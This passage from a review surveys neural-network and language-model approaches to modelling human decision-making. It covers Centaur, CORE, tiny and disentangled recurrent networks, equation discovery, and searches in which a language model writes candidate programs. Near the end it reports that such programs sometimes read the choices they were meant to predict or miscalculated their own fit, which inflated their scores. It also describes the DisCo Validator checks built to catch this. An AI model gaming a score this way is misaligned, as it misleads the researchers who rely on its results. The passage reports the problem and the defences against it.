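This is the learning rule from the earlier slot-machine example, applied to whatever the model has just read. But CORE's rates of learning and forgetting depend on the context, and it stacks several of these memories in layers.

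Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. On held-out sessions, it predicted better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with a total loss about a third lower and five orders of magnitude fewer parameters. This is limited evidence for the value of CORE's psychological ingredients, because an ordinary neural network of similar size, trained on the same data, also had a lower total loss than Centaur. Centaur's original training covered only the tasks in Psych-101, so gaps in its training data may explain much of the difference. The comparison with the ordinary network is fairer, and CORE predicted better than that network in all 62 studies.

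To test its simulated behaviour, they used AI agents to write a simulator for each experiment and a script that checked for the effects reported in the original study. CORE reproduced 50 of 67:

| Type of task | Effects reproduced by CORE | Example of an effect it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 11 | People do better when they also see what the other option would have paid |
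| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 | People prefer the option that wins more often |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | Clearer instructions make people plan more |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | Practising one rule at a time reduces confusion between rules |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | The wording of a moral dilemma changes people's answers |

In six of the 17 misses, the effect went in the right direction but was not statistically significant. Some of these effects are unreliable in people too, appearing in only 65 to 85 per cent of samples redrawn from the original participants. CORE was also trained only on transcripts, which probably explains its difficulty with language and social judgement.

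This partly meets the demand for severe tests, since a model that merely repeated earlier choices would fail many of them, but it does so only for CORE, not for Centaur. Researchers can also remove parts of CORE to see what they contribute. It reproduced just 22 effects with only one layer, and 42 with forgetting removed.

A component that improves CORE's predictions does not necessarily have a counterpart in people. For instance, CORE predicted new sessions better when its input was represented as speech sounds than as the word fragments that language models normally use. But the word-fragment version had over 150 times as many parameters for representing its input, and it fitted the training data better. The speech sounds may therefore have helped by making the model harder to overfit, whether or not participants sounded out the words.

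### What the models use in a transcript

Some researchers suspect that Centaur predicts responses from patterns in the sequence of key presses without using the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions from one version of the transcripts and replaced them in another with an instruction to always choose the key J. A third version contained only the keys people had pressed.

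Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading instruction, and on two when given only the key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial cues. But every change made its predictions significantly worse on every task, so it was using at least some of the information they had removed.

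The tests with altered instructions are also weaker evidence against Centaur than they seem. A transcript without instructions can still describe each tree a participant considered planting, the points they earned and the points they missed, and a careful reader could work out the task from these. Centaur is also meant to predict which keys participants press, so it should ignore an instruction to always press J if the transcript shows that participants did not. The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss, although a person's habit of repeating or alternating choices does help predict their next one.

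Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger test on models of their own, which they had also trained on Psych-101. Their measure was

retention = (chance loss − loss with altered text) / (chance loss − loss with full text)

A retention score of 1 means the model predicts as well as before, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative score means worse than guessing. Across 27 experiments and eight models, the average score was 0.84 without the instructions. Also replacing what people saw and the feedback they received with generic phrases such as "a shape" lowered it to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal description of the possible responses, it was −0.26.

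Choice history alone is therefore not enough for these models on most tasks. But scores below zero mean the models made confident wrong predictions, which unfamiliar wording might cause by itself. To measure how much information the choices contain, researchers would have to train a model on choices alone.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the trials are independent, and shuffling made almost no difference to the models' predictions. In a task about delayed payments, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. These results are consistent with the models using order only where it matters, but Oh and Gobet could find only one experiment in which order was clearly irrelevant.

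In the code-reading studies, Lehmen and colleagues found that Centaur relied less on earlier responses than Llama did, and benefited more from information about the task.

### Similar scores from unlike systems

Da Pelo and colleagues object that systems nobody considers models of the mind can score almost as well as Centaur. They gave five general-purpose language models access to a document about the rewards in the two-step task and asked them to play it. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 (lower is better), compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model.

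They acknowledge that the scores are not directly comparable, because they estimated the probabilities from each system's repeated responses, whereas Centaur's come directly from the model. The bigger problem is that the scores seem to have depended on the current trial's reward, which participants did not know before choosing. In a control test that removed this information from the documents, the two systems they report on scored 0.67 and 0.69, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary language models can match Centaur, though the general point about underdetermination still holds.

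Centaur was rated 0.42 out of 1 overall for its plausibility as a model of human thinking. It scored 0.96 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for working the way people do according to theories of learning. Changing the weights in the scoring formula by up to 30 per cent gave overall scores between 0.32 and 0.51.

The judgements behind the scores matter more than how they are weighted. Centaur got no credit for learning from feedback because its parameters stay fixed during a task, even though it can adapt by reading what has happened so far. It also got no credit for planning because nobody built an explicit planning calculation into it. A network could learn to do such a calculation internally, and scores based on its design cannot show whether Centaur has.

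Their objection about response times is stronger. Centaur's developers found that its uncertainty about a choice accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how long people took, compared with 77 per cent for cognitive models and 75 per cent for Llama. People are generally slower when they are less certain, so any model that predicts choice probabilities well should also predict response times well. The result therefore adds little evidence that Centaur reaches its answers as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues have similar doubts about the developers' claim that fine-tuning brought Centaur's internal activity closer to brain recordings.

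### How large the models need to be

Models much smaller than Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, can be about as accurate, at least on familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters and tested them on new participants in 38 tasks from Psych-101. Eight models from two families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537, compared with 0.524 for Oh and Gobet's own reproduction of Centaur.

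Fine-tuning improved these eight models by an average of 0.188, about ten times the 0.019 gained by going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within one family. Larger adapters could also make up for a smaller model. With adapters of rank 64, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.513, slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter model with adapters of rank 4.

Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that the models had not trained on. The same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest in each family did clearly better than the others. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. A small model can therefore replace Centaur for predicting new people on known tasks, but most small models are a poor choice for new tasks, even after training on millions of human decisions.

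More participants would probably not help much, since each doubling of the training data brought a smaller improvement than the last. More kinds of experiment might help, but Oh and Gobet could not test this because they kept all 160 experiments in every version of their training data.

### Predicting a particular person

Some researchers hope to go further and build "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person would, based on an interview with that person or their survey answers. Such a system can predict a group's overall choices accurately while getting many individuals wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 60 per cent of their twins do too. The group prediction is exactly right, but if each twin's answer is unrelated to its own person's, the two will agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

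Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether models predict individuals' behaviour more accurately when given information about them. Before each transcript, they added a short mock interview giving whatever was known of the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This made almost no difference to accuracy, with effects ranging from 0.02 standard deviations worse to 0.02 better, depending on the model. Results were similar for developmental experiments alone, in which age is known to affect behaviour.

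These facts may have added little because the models could already see the person's earlier choices in the same session. Personal details could still help a system that has no other information about the person, and a long interview could still help more than a few facts. Training may also help. Oh and Gobet cite work by Kolluri and colleagues on social science surveys, in which training a model on contrasting pairs of answers improved its accuracy for individuals more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

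Psych-101 and Psych-201 limit what researchers can learn about individuals because neither lets them follow a participant from one experiment to another. A model might detect that someone is cautious with gambles, but researchers cannot use the data to check whether that person is also cautious when learning a new task. To separate the influence of the person from that of the task, they need the same people to take part in many experiments.

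Most studies that simulate participants use chat assistants, but Binz and colleagues found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting human responses. On average, predictions worsened by 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions and by 0.14 after training to reason. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Assistants are trained to give correct and helpful answers, which people in experiments often don't give. Further training on human responses can instead make a model more like people, as it did with Centaur.

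A model that predicts human choices well may do so only for some groups of people. Centaur's developers acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. A high average score on such data is weak evidence of how well the model predicts anyone else's choices. Psych-201 includes more cross-cultural studies and records nationality where possible, so researchers can now check accuracy for different groups separately.

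The range of experiments is also narrow, because each one has to work as text. Orr and colleagues point out that many of the original participants saw pictures or had to respond within a time limit, whereas Centaur is given a written description. Their example is a task that tests whether people can stop themselves pressing a key, where the written version leaves out much of what makes stopping difficult. Nobody had tested whether people respond to the written versions in the same way as to the originals.

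### Uses that the evidence supports

Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate the noise ceiling, and do not regard them as theories of cognition. In the completeness formula, the fine-tuned model's loss would replace the lookup table's error. If guessing has a loss of 0.69 on a task, a theory 0.60 and the fine-tuned model 0.52, the theory is about half complete. Researchers can then look at the choices that the model predicts but the theory does not. Centaur's developers did this to improve a theory of how people choose between products.

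This works best for tasks and populations that the training data cover. Researchers also need to check why the model predicts better than the theory. If it does so by using each person's earlier choices, as it seemed to in the experiments on gambles and delayed payments, the theory may be leaving out differences between people rather than a step in thinking that everyone shares. Fitting the theory to each person separately would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

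Simulated participants could also help researchers plan experiments by suggesting which designs are likely to produce a clear effect. Because Centaur failed in the reversal and horizon tasks, researchers should first check that the model, running by itself, reproduces known effects in closely related experiments, rather than rely only on its score for predicting the next choice.

None of this shows which strategy produced a choice. Researchers could ask a model about pairs of products for which take-the-best and the weighted sum predict different choices, but its answers would only be predictions, which they would still need to test on shoppers.

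## Extracting theories from neural networks fitted to behaviour

If a neural network predicts people's choices well, the choices must contain a pattern, but researchers can rarely tell what the pattern is from the network's parameters. They get a theory out of such a network in two main ways. They can write a readable cognitive model and use the network to find that model's mistakes, or they can build the network so that people can read it directly.

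### Using a predictor to find a theory's mistakes

The traditional way to improve a cognitive model is to look at its largest errors and work out what they have in common. In a very large data set, though, the largest errors are often flukes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the model with a flexible predictor instead of with the raw data. Their method is a loop:

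1. Train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, on a large data set.
2. Fit a readable model to the same data.
3. Find the cases where the two disagree most.
4. Work out what those cases have in common, add it to the readable model and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the readable model predicts about as well as the network. "Regret" in the name refers to errors a better model could have avoided.

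To see why this filters out noise, suppose that each response y is a true value f plus random noise with variance σ², and that the readable model predicts g. The average squared gap between the data and the model is then

average (y − g)² = average (f − g)² + σ²

Only the first term on the right reflects the model's mistakes. If p is the predictor's output, the gap between the predictor and the model is

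average (p − g)² = average (f − g)² + 2 × average (f − g)(p − f) + average (p − f)²

Two terms that depend on the predictor's error, p − f, replace the noise. More training data usually reduces that error but doesn't make individual responses less noisy. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the predictor is the better guide once the two new terms add up to less than σ².

That condition is not quite enough. If the predictor makes exactly the same mistakes as the readable model, the condition holds but the gap between them is zero, so the comparison reveals nothing. Four invented pairs of products, each shown to ten shoppers, illustrate what can happen. The numbers are proportions choosing A:

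| Case | True rate | Ten shoppers | Readable model | Predictor | Gap with data | Gap with predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluke in the data | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Real effect | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Predictor wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Both models wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The predictor helps in the first two cases. In the third, researchers who relied on it would look for an effect that does not exist, and in the fourth they would miss a real effect.

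In practice, nobody knows the true rates. Agrawal and colleagues treated the predictor as good enough once it outperformed the readable model on held-out data, but a predictor can be more accurate on average and still be wrong about particular kinds of cases.

### Moral dilemmas

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide which of two groups a driverless car should spare. The decisions they used were all between groups of pedestrians. Their readable model gave each group a value by adding up a utility for each character and a strength for each moral principle that applied. At first the model had two principles, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally.

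The largest gap between this model and the data came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill the people, compared with only 11 to 26 per cent in 44 similar dilemmas. With 649 participants, chance is very unlikely to explain this result, so it may have been a recording error. The network predicted 17 per cent, close to the model's 12 per cent, so comparing the model with the network correctly did not flag this case.

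The largest gaps between the model's predictions and the network's were more informative. They occurred when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. The model's two penalties together outweighed the person's higher utility, so it wrongly predicted that most participants would kill the person. The researchers added a principle of saving humans over animals. After four rounds of such changes, the model's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's.

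They then tested three of the patterns they had found in preregistered experiments, with about 2,000 new participants. In all 18 comparisons, people were less willing to save a criminal than other humans when the alternative was a dog. Another experiment tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. These experiments are good evidence for the patterns, but weaker evidence for the researchers' explanations of them, such as that participants see criminals as less than fully human.

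### Gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used a related approach in "Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making" (2021). They collected choices between about 13,000 pairs of gambles and trained a series of networks, each limited by the assumptions of one class of theories. One network, for example, had to combine a value for each outcome with a weight for its probability, as prospect theory does, but could learn any shape for the value and weighting functions.

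The least restricted network, which could compare every part of one gamble with every part of the other, predicted best. Theories that value each gamble separately must therefore miss something predictable. The researchers proposed Mixture of Theories, which has two value curves and two probability curves and blends them differently for different pairs of gambles. It predicted almost as well as the least restricted network, but a network sets the blend, so the theory is only partly readable.

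A predictor trained on this data set can also mislead. "Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making" (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of bias in the data. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, the online participants' choices were unusually close to an even split, probably because they responded more randomly than people in a laboratory. A network trained on these choices will reproduce that tendency, and so will a theory revised to match the network.

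### Expert ratings

Both of these projects needed enormous data sets to train a predictor. Centaur's developers avoided this by using Centaur, which had already learned from many experiments, as the predictor. They applied it to the study of fewer than 100 participants that the shopper example is based on.

The developers first asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One explanation it produced was that people count the favourable ratings and follow the most valid expert only if there is a tie. The developers turned this into a cognitive model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. The new model scored better than take-the-best, tallying and the weighted sum, but its score of 181.7 was far worse than Centaur's 72.5.

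The developers then examined the ten responses where Centaur's advantage was largest. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more valid expert preferred it, as when a shopper picks A on pair 1. The strict rule about ties could not produce such choices, so the developers replaced it with a blend of take-the-best and tallying. The revised model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

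It also had a protected exceedance probability of 0.83. This measure assumes that each participant follows one of the candidate models, and gives the probability that a particular model is the most common in the group. "Protected" means that it allows for the possibility that all the models are equally common:

protected probability = (1 − q) × unprotected probability + q / number of models

Here q is the probability that the models are equally common. With five models, an unprotected probability of 0.95 and a q of 0.16 would give 0.83. This does not mean that 83 per cent of participants used the revised model, or that the model has an 83 per cent chance of being true, since all the candidates could be wrong.

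The developers concluded that people combine simple strategies and do not use a weighted sum. But their blend is a weighted sum too. If s is the share given to take-the-best, the four experts' weights are

1, 1 − 0.5s, 1 − 0.75s, 1 − 0.875s

At s = 0 this is tallying, and at s = 1 it makes the same choices as take-the-best, apart from noise. At s = 0.35 the weights are about 1, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.69, close to the experts' validities rescaled to start at 1 (1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67). The revised model beat a weighted sum with fixed weights, but its fit cannot show whether people blend two strategies or weigh the experts differently from their stated validities.

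The developers also compared the models on the same participants whose responses had prompted the revision. A new experiment, like those that followed the Moral Machine analysis, would have been a stronger test.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) replaces the human with a reasoning model, which revises the cognitive model's code after seeing the responses that Centaur predicts better than the cognitive model does. The paper reports that the resulting models match Centaur's predictions and remain interpretable. Agrawal and colleagues saw the human step as a safeguard, because a person can reject a pattern that predicts well but makes no psychological sense.

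### Networks small enough to plot

A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice. Networks of this kind often carry dozens or hundreds of numbers, which makes them hard to understand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, showed that between one and four are often enough. Each number, h, belongs to one unit of the network and changes according to

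new h = old h + (1 − z) × (n − old h)

This has the same form as the learning rule for slot machines, with 1 − z as the learning rate and n in place of the payout. But the network computes both from its current state, the last choice, and what followed that choice, so it can learn quickly in some situations and slowly in others.

The researchers fitted separate networks to individual animals and people on six tasks in which rewards change over time:

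| Task | Subjects | Network size that predicted well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two options whose reward rates sometimes swap | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 2 units (monkeys) |
| Two-step task with two first choices | 4 rats, 10 mice | 2 units (rats) |
| The same, but the usual destinations also swap | 17 mice | 4 units |
| Three options whose reward rates change | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5 to 20 units |
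| Two-step task with choices at both steps | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 units |

They compared the networks with more than 30 hand-made models on the animal tasks and more than ten on the human ones. Tiny networks predicted held-out choices better than hand-made models with the same number of variables, but some of the improvements were small. A network with one or two units also has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with two to ten for a typical hand-made model. Testing on held-out choices guards against overfitting, but the networks are still less restrictive theories than the hand-made models.

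The networks also need more data. They required 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the hand-made models, but each person had completed only 150 to 200. For people, Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then trained a tiny network to copy its predictions for each individual. For one mouse, the same method reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. But the tiny network may partly reflect what the large one learned from other subjects.

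With one unit and two options, researchers can plot everything the network does. They measure preference as

L = log(probability of option 1 / probability of option 2)

and plot the change in L after each trial against L before it, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome. At L = 0 the animal is indifferent, and at L = −2 it has a 12 per cent chance of choosing option 1. If an unexpected reward from option 1 then raises L by 1.5, the chance goes up to 38 per cent.

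Different theories produce different curves. Under a standard learning rule, repeated failures move the animal towards indifference, whereas under Bayesian inference about which option is currently better, a failure of one option counts as a success for the other. A one-unit network fitted to a monkey's behaviour mostly resembled the learning rule, but the bend in its curves implied that the learning rate depended on the monkey's current preference. None of the hand-made models had this feature.

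A two-unit network suggested a new rule for the same task. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option, not towards zero:

new chosen value = chosen value + a × (other value − chosen value)

Suppose the monkey tries an option worth 0.2 when the other is worth 0.8, and gets no reward. With a = 0.5, the new rule raises the failed option's value to 0.5, whereas a standard rule with the same rate would lower it to 0.1. Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to a hand-made model, which predicted better than models with conventional forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This result is more useful than the network's score alone because other researchers can now look for the same effect in new animals.

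The researchers also fitted their networks to simulated learners. The best network had the same number of variables as the learner and predicted its choices as well as the true model did. This is encouraging, but the simulated learners all followed familiar strategies.

### Making information costly

In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues penalise a network for the information it uses, rather than limiting its size. Their disentangled recurrent network starts with five variables, each updated by its own small network. Every connection that carries a variable forward in time, or feeds information into an update, adds random noise. A signal x comes out as a random draw with mean m × x and standard deviation s. Most of the information gets through when m is near 1 and s is small, and only noise gets through when m = 0 and s = 1.

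The penalty measures how far the output is from pure noise:

cost = ½ × (m²x² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A closed channel costs nothing. A signal of 1 passing through with m = 1 and s = 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of all costs

where λ sets the price of information. A channel stays open only if it improves predictions enough to justify its cost, so researchers can see which variables the network uses and what affects each one.

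Miller and colleagues first tested this on two simulated learners. One keeps a separate value for each option. The other uses a running average of the rewards from all options to adjust its preference between them. In both cases the network kept two variables, closed the other three and recovered the correct connections. Each test used half a million simulated choices, far more than a psychologist could collect from one person.

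They then fitted the disentangled networks to data from 20 rats choosing between two options with drifting rewards. Researchers had already worked extensively on a model of these data that combined seeking recent rewards, repeating recent choices and a slow tendency resembling the gambler's fallacy. The networks predicted the rats' choices about as well as this model, and slightly better when the penalty on information was low. With that low penalty, they also matched a conventional recurrent network.

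The size of the penalty affects the theory as well as the fit. For one rat, a high penalty produced a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with repetition. A lower penalty produced a separate variable for repetition, and a still lower one added a very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated. In the hand-made model, the slow variable influences choices directly but doesn't change how the others are updated. The researchers recommend fitting several networks at each penalty and inspecting the results, so people still have to decide which version is worth pursuing.

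Other teams have applied the method beyond such tasks. Liu et al. (2024) used it to study monkeys playing a competitive game, where a standard learning model had only partly explained the animals' choices. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends it to people doing a more complex task with hidden structure.

### From networks to equations

Researchers still have to interpret a disentangled network from plots. SPICE (Sparse, Interpretable Cognitive Equations) writes a network's rules as formulas. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* (2024) presents it as a way to find cognitive models without relying on hand-made equations. SPICE first fits a recurrent network to people's choices, then uses sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), a method from physics and engineering, to find simple equations that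 describe how the network's variables change.

SINDy begins with a library of possible terms, such as a variable, its square and its product with another variable, and looks for coefficients that satisfy

change in variables ≈ library of terms × coefficients

while setting as many coefficients as possible to zero. One example in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) had 35 candidate terms for each of three equations, and the 25 most complex terms all received coefficients of zero. For someone who learns about slot machines at a rate of 0.1, a successful search would reduce the library to

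change in value = 0.1 × payout − 0.1 × value

which is the original learning rule. The network is necessary because SINDy needs to know the value on each trial, and people's choices do not reveal it directly. If the network's estimates of the value are wrong, however, SINDy may produce a neat equation for the wrong process.

Researchers still make some of the theoretical decisions. SPICE's *Weinhardt et al. 2024 Case Study*, a tutorial with 50 simulated learners, combines trainable parts with equations written in advance. Researchers also choose the library of candidate terms for SINDy, which cannot find a rule that needs a term missing from that library.

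The best comparison with hand-made models comes from a related paper, *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette et al.), which reports that its model predicted better than traditional ones in eight of nine published data sets. This suggests the discovered equations can apply beyond a single experiment, at least within reward learning.

### What a readable network leaves open

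Most work on readable networks concerns tasks where a person or animal repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives a reward. These tasks suit the method because a few numbers can summarise the relevant past. It is much less clear that a few numbers could summarise what someone uses to understand a story or plan a career. Ji-An and colleagues accept that their approach may be hard to scale, and Miller and colleagues expect more complex tasks might require prohibitively large data sets.

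Even in a simple task, a readable and accurate equation may not describe how the person chose. In the earlier slot-machine example, a player who updates a running value and forgets the individual payouts reaches 0.19 after two payouts of 1. A player who remembers both payouts and weights the latest by 0.1 and the earlier one by 0.09 also reaches 0.19. The two methods give the same value for any sequence of payouts, so neither the choices nor a network fitted to them could show which one the player used. Testing whether the player can accurately recall the individual payouts might help distinguish them.

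Miller and colleagues call this limitation fundamental to any method that infers mental processes from behaviour, and say their networks generate hypotheses but don't test them. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring models to predict brain activity as well as choices. A disentangled network is well suited to this because it gives a value for each of its variables on every trial, which researchers can compare with brain recordings. They can also switch off one variable in the network and check whether silencing the corresponding brain activity in an animal changes the animal's choices in the same way.

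## Searching for cognitive models written as programs

Program synthesis is an automatic search for computer code that meets a stated test. With disentangled networks and SPICE, researchers first fit a network and then work out what theory it contains. In program synthesis, a language model writes each candidate theory directly as a short program, so researchers don't have to extract it from a network. The search keeps the programs that best match people's responses.

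### How the search works

Most of these systems use a version of the same loop:

1. Researchers write a prompt that describes the experiment, often with some participants' data and an example program.
2. A language model replies with one or more new programs.
3. Ordinary software runs each program on human data. If the program has parameters, the software also finds the values that fit best.
4. Each program gets a score, and poor ones drop out.
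5. The best programs go into the next prompt, and the language model tries to improve on them.
6. After a set number of rounds, researchers test the best program on data that the search did not use.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) notes that the language model's parameters usually stay fixed during this process. Any improvement then comes from what the prompts contain.

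The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which works like the Akaike criterion but usually penalises parameters more heavily:

BIC = k × log(n) − 2 × log-likelihood

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and lower scores are better. With 100 choices, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 4.6 points, so it lowers the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.3.

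Researchers can test code more strictly than prose. A stated reason may fit several strategies, but a program gives a definite prediction for every pair of products, including pairs the shopper has never seen. Researchers can run two programs to find the pairs where their predictions differ, delete a line to see whether the predictions change, or have a program do the whole task and compare its behaviour with people's. But the names and comments in a program are still prose, and can misdescribe what the code does.

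The search may also miss good programs. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish and colleagues point out that a tiny edit can break a program, and that language models tend to favour ideas and styles from their training text.

### GeCCo and evolutionary search

Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, introduced a system called GeCCo. In each of ten rounds, a language model writes three programs, and software fits them to data that were not in the prompt. The next prompt contains the best program so far and a list of parameter names already tried. The researchers compared the resulting programs with the best published model for each of four tasks:

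| Task | Published model | Its BIC | Program's BIC | What the program does differently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between products with four rated features | Weighted sum with four fitted weights | 52.0 | 39.4 | Adjusts all the weights with one number |
| Choosing between two options and seeing both outcomes | Four learning rates | 85.2 | 78.0 | Forgets the unchosen option's value and tracks missed rewards separately |
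| Two-step task | Mixture of planning and habit | 437.4 | 432.5 | Learns at different rates from common and rare journeys |
| Learning three or six associations | Working memory plus gradual learning | 275.2 | 267.3 | Changes the learning rate with the number of items |

The difference on the two-step task was not statistically significant.

The first task has the same structure as the shopper's. The program multiplies each expert's validity by a discount, d, once for every place the expert stands below the top. With the shopper's four experts, the weights are

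0.9, 0.8d, 0.7d², 0.6d³

At d = 1 this is the weighted sum. Below about 0.6 it makes the same choices as take-the-best, and at about 1.14 the weights are almost equal, so it behaves much like tallying. The published model can also reproduce all three strategies, but it needs four fitted weights. If each person made 100 choices, the penalty for three extra parameters would be 13.8 points, more than the 12.6 separating the two models. The program therefore probably scored better because it was simpler, not because it fitted the choices better. It is also only one of several compact formulas for such choices. Centaur's developers, for example, arrived at a blend of take-the-best and tallying.

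Rmus and colleagues used Centaur to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best that any model could do. Their programs predicted behaviour about as well as Centaur on the product and two-step tasks and better on the other two. On the task with two outcomes, the programs' total negative log-likelihood was 26, against 54 for Centaur, so Centaur can't be a good estimate of the noise ceiling there.

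Some of these programs may partly reproduce models from the language model's training data. The two-step program resembled a model that the researchers who collected the data had already published. Rmus and colleagues found no sign that the language model had memorised the text of the prompts, but this check could not show whether it had already learned the published theories. Copying known models is unlikely to explain the programs fully, however. When Rmus and colleagues removed parts of the prompt, they found that feedback from earlier rounds mattered most, improving BIC by about 17 points, compared with 13 for the participants' data and 10 for the task description.

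Rmus and colleagues also tested whether GeCCo could recover known models from simulated choices. It found the main features of take-the-best and tallying, and it correctly identified a learner with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. But when the simulated learner tended to repeat its last choice, GeCCo returned a program with forgetting, in which values fade. The two are easy to confuse because, if the value of the unchosen option fades, the chosen one looks better by comparison and the player is more likely to repeat it. This casts doubt on the second program in the table, which includes forgetting but no tendency to repeat. Rmus and colleagues suggest that forgetting may remove the need for a repetition parameter, but the search may have mistaken repetition for forgetting, as it did in their test.

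In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) ran a longer search. They adapted FunSearch, an evolutionary tool that keeps a population of programs and has a language model produce variations on the better ones. They studied one classic reward-learning task in three species, whereas GeCCo covered four kinds of human task. Their programs outperformed the best existing model for each species. According to Rmus and colleagues, GeCCo takes hours and the evolutionary search takes days. The results don't show which method finds better theories, because the two studies used different data and compared their programs with different published models.

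*Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the project, presents such programs as readable and accurate. But a search for accuracy alone can produce long programs. DataDIVER, the system in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, rewards programs for being simple as well as accurate. Its programs also made new predictions, and some of these held up when the researchers reanalysed existing data, which is better evidence for the programs than a good score alone.

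### Programs that use the answer

When a program predicts a person's tenth choice, the data file it reads also contains that choice and every later one. A search that rewards accuracy may therefore favour programs that use information the person did not have. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a system called DisCo to prevent this. It uses an evolutionary search, but a component called the Validator rejects any program that fails one of four checks:

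- The same data and parameters must always give the same predictions, which rules out random draws.
- The prediction for a choice must not depend on that choice.
- Predictions must stay the same when the software scrambles later data.
- The program must not use negative positions in a list. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so a program that asks for the "previous" choice on the first trial would get the final choice of the session.

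Kwon and colleagues removed the Validator in a test on the two-step task. Up to 17.8 per cent of the programs that the search accepted then used random draws, up to 2.5 per cent used the choice they were predicting, and none used later trials. Random draws can inflate a score because a search that keeps the best of many candidates will also keep some that scored well by chance.

Scores often looked much better without the safeguards. With a simple learning model as the starting point, the average BIC (lower is better) was 221 for the full system, 199 without the Validator, and 158 when the researchers also removed DisCo's other safeguard, the Cleaner. In one run it fell to 37. Each score covered 200 choices per person, so a BIC of 37 means the program typically assigned a probability of at least 0.91 to the choice a person made, compared with about 0.60 for the full system. The most likely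 explanation is that the program was using the choices it was supposed to predict.

Kwon and colleagues then compared DisCo with GeCCo, using the same language model, starting models and number of candidates. On each of three tasks, DisCo produced a valid final program in all five runs, and GeCCo did so in three of five. Some of GeCCo's invalid programs used the responses they were supposed to predict. Others calculated their own fit incorrectly, which is possible because GeCCo lets the language model write that part of the code. The language model had 32 billion parameters, less than half as many as the models Rmus and colleagues used, so GeCCo might fail less often with a larger one.

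Among the valid programs, which system scored better depended on the test:

| Task | Fitted to first half of trials, scored on second half | Fitted to and scored on all trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step task | DisCo 221.3, GeCCo 231.7 | DisCo 384.9, GeCCo 384.6 |
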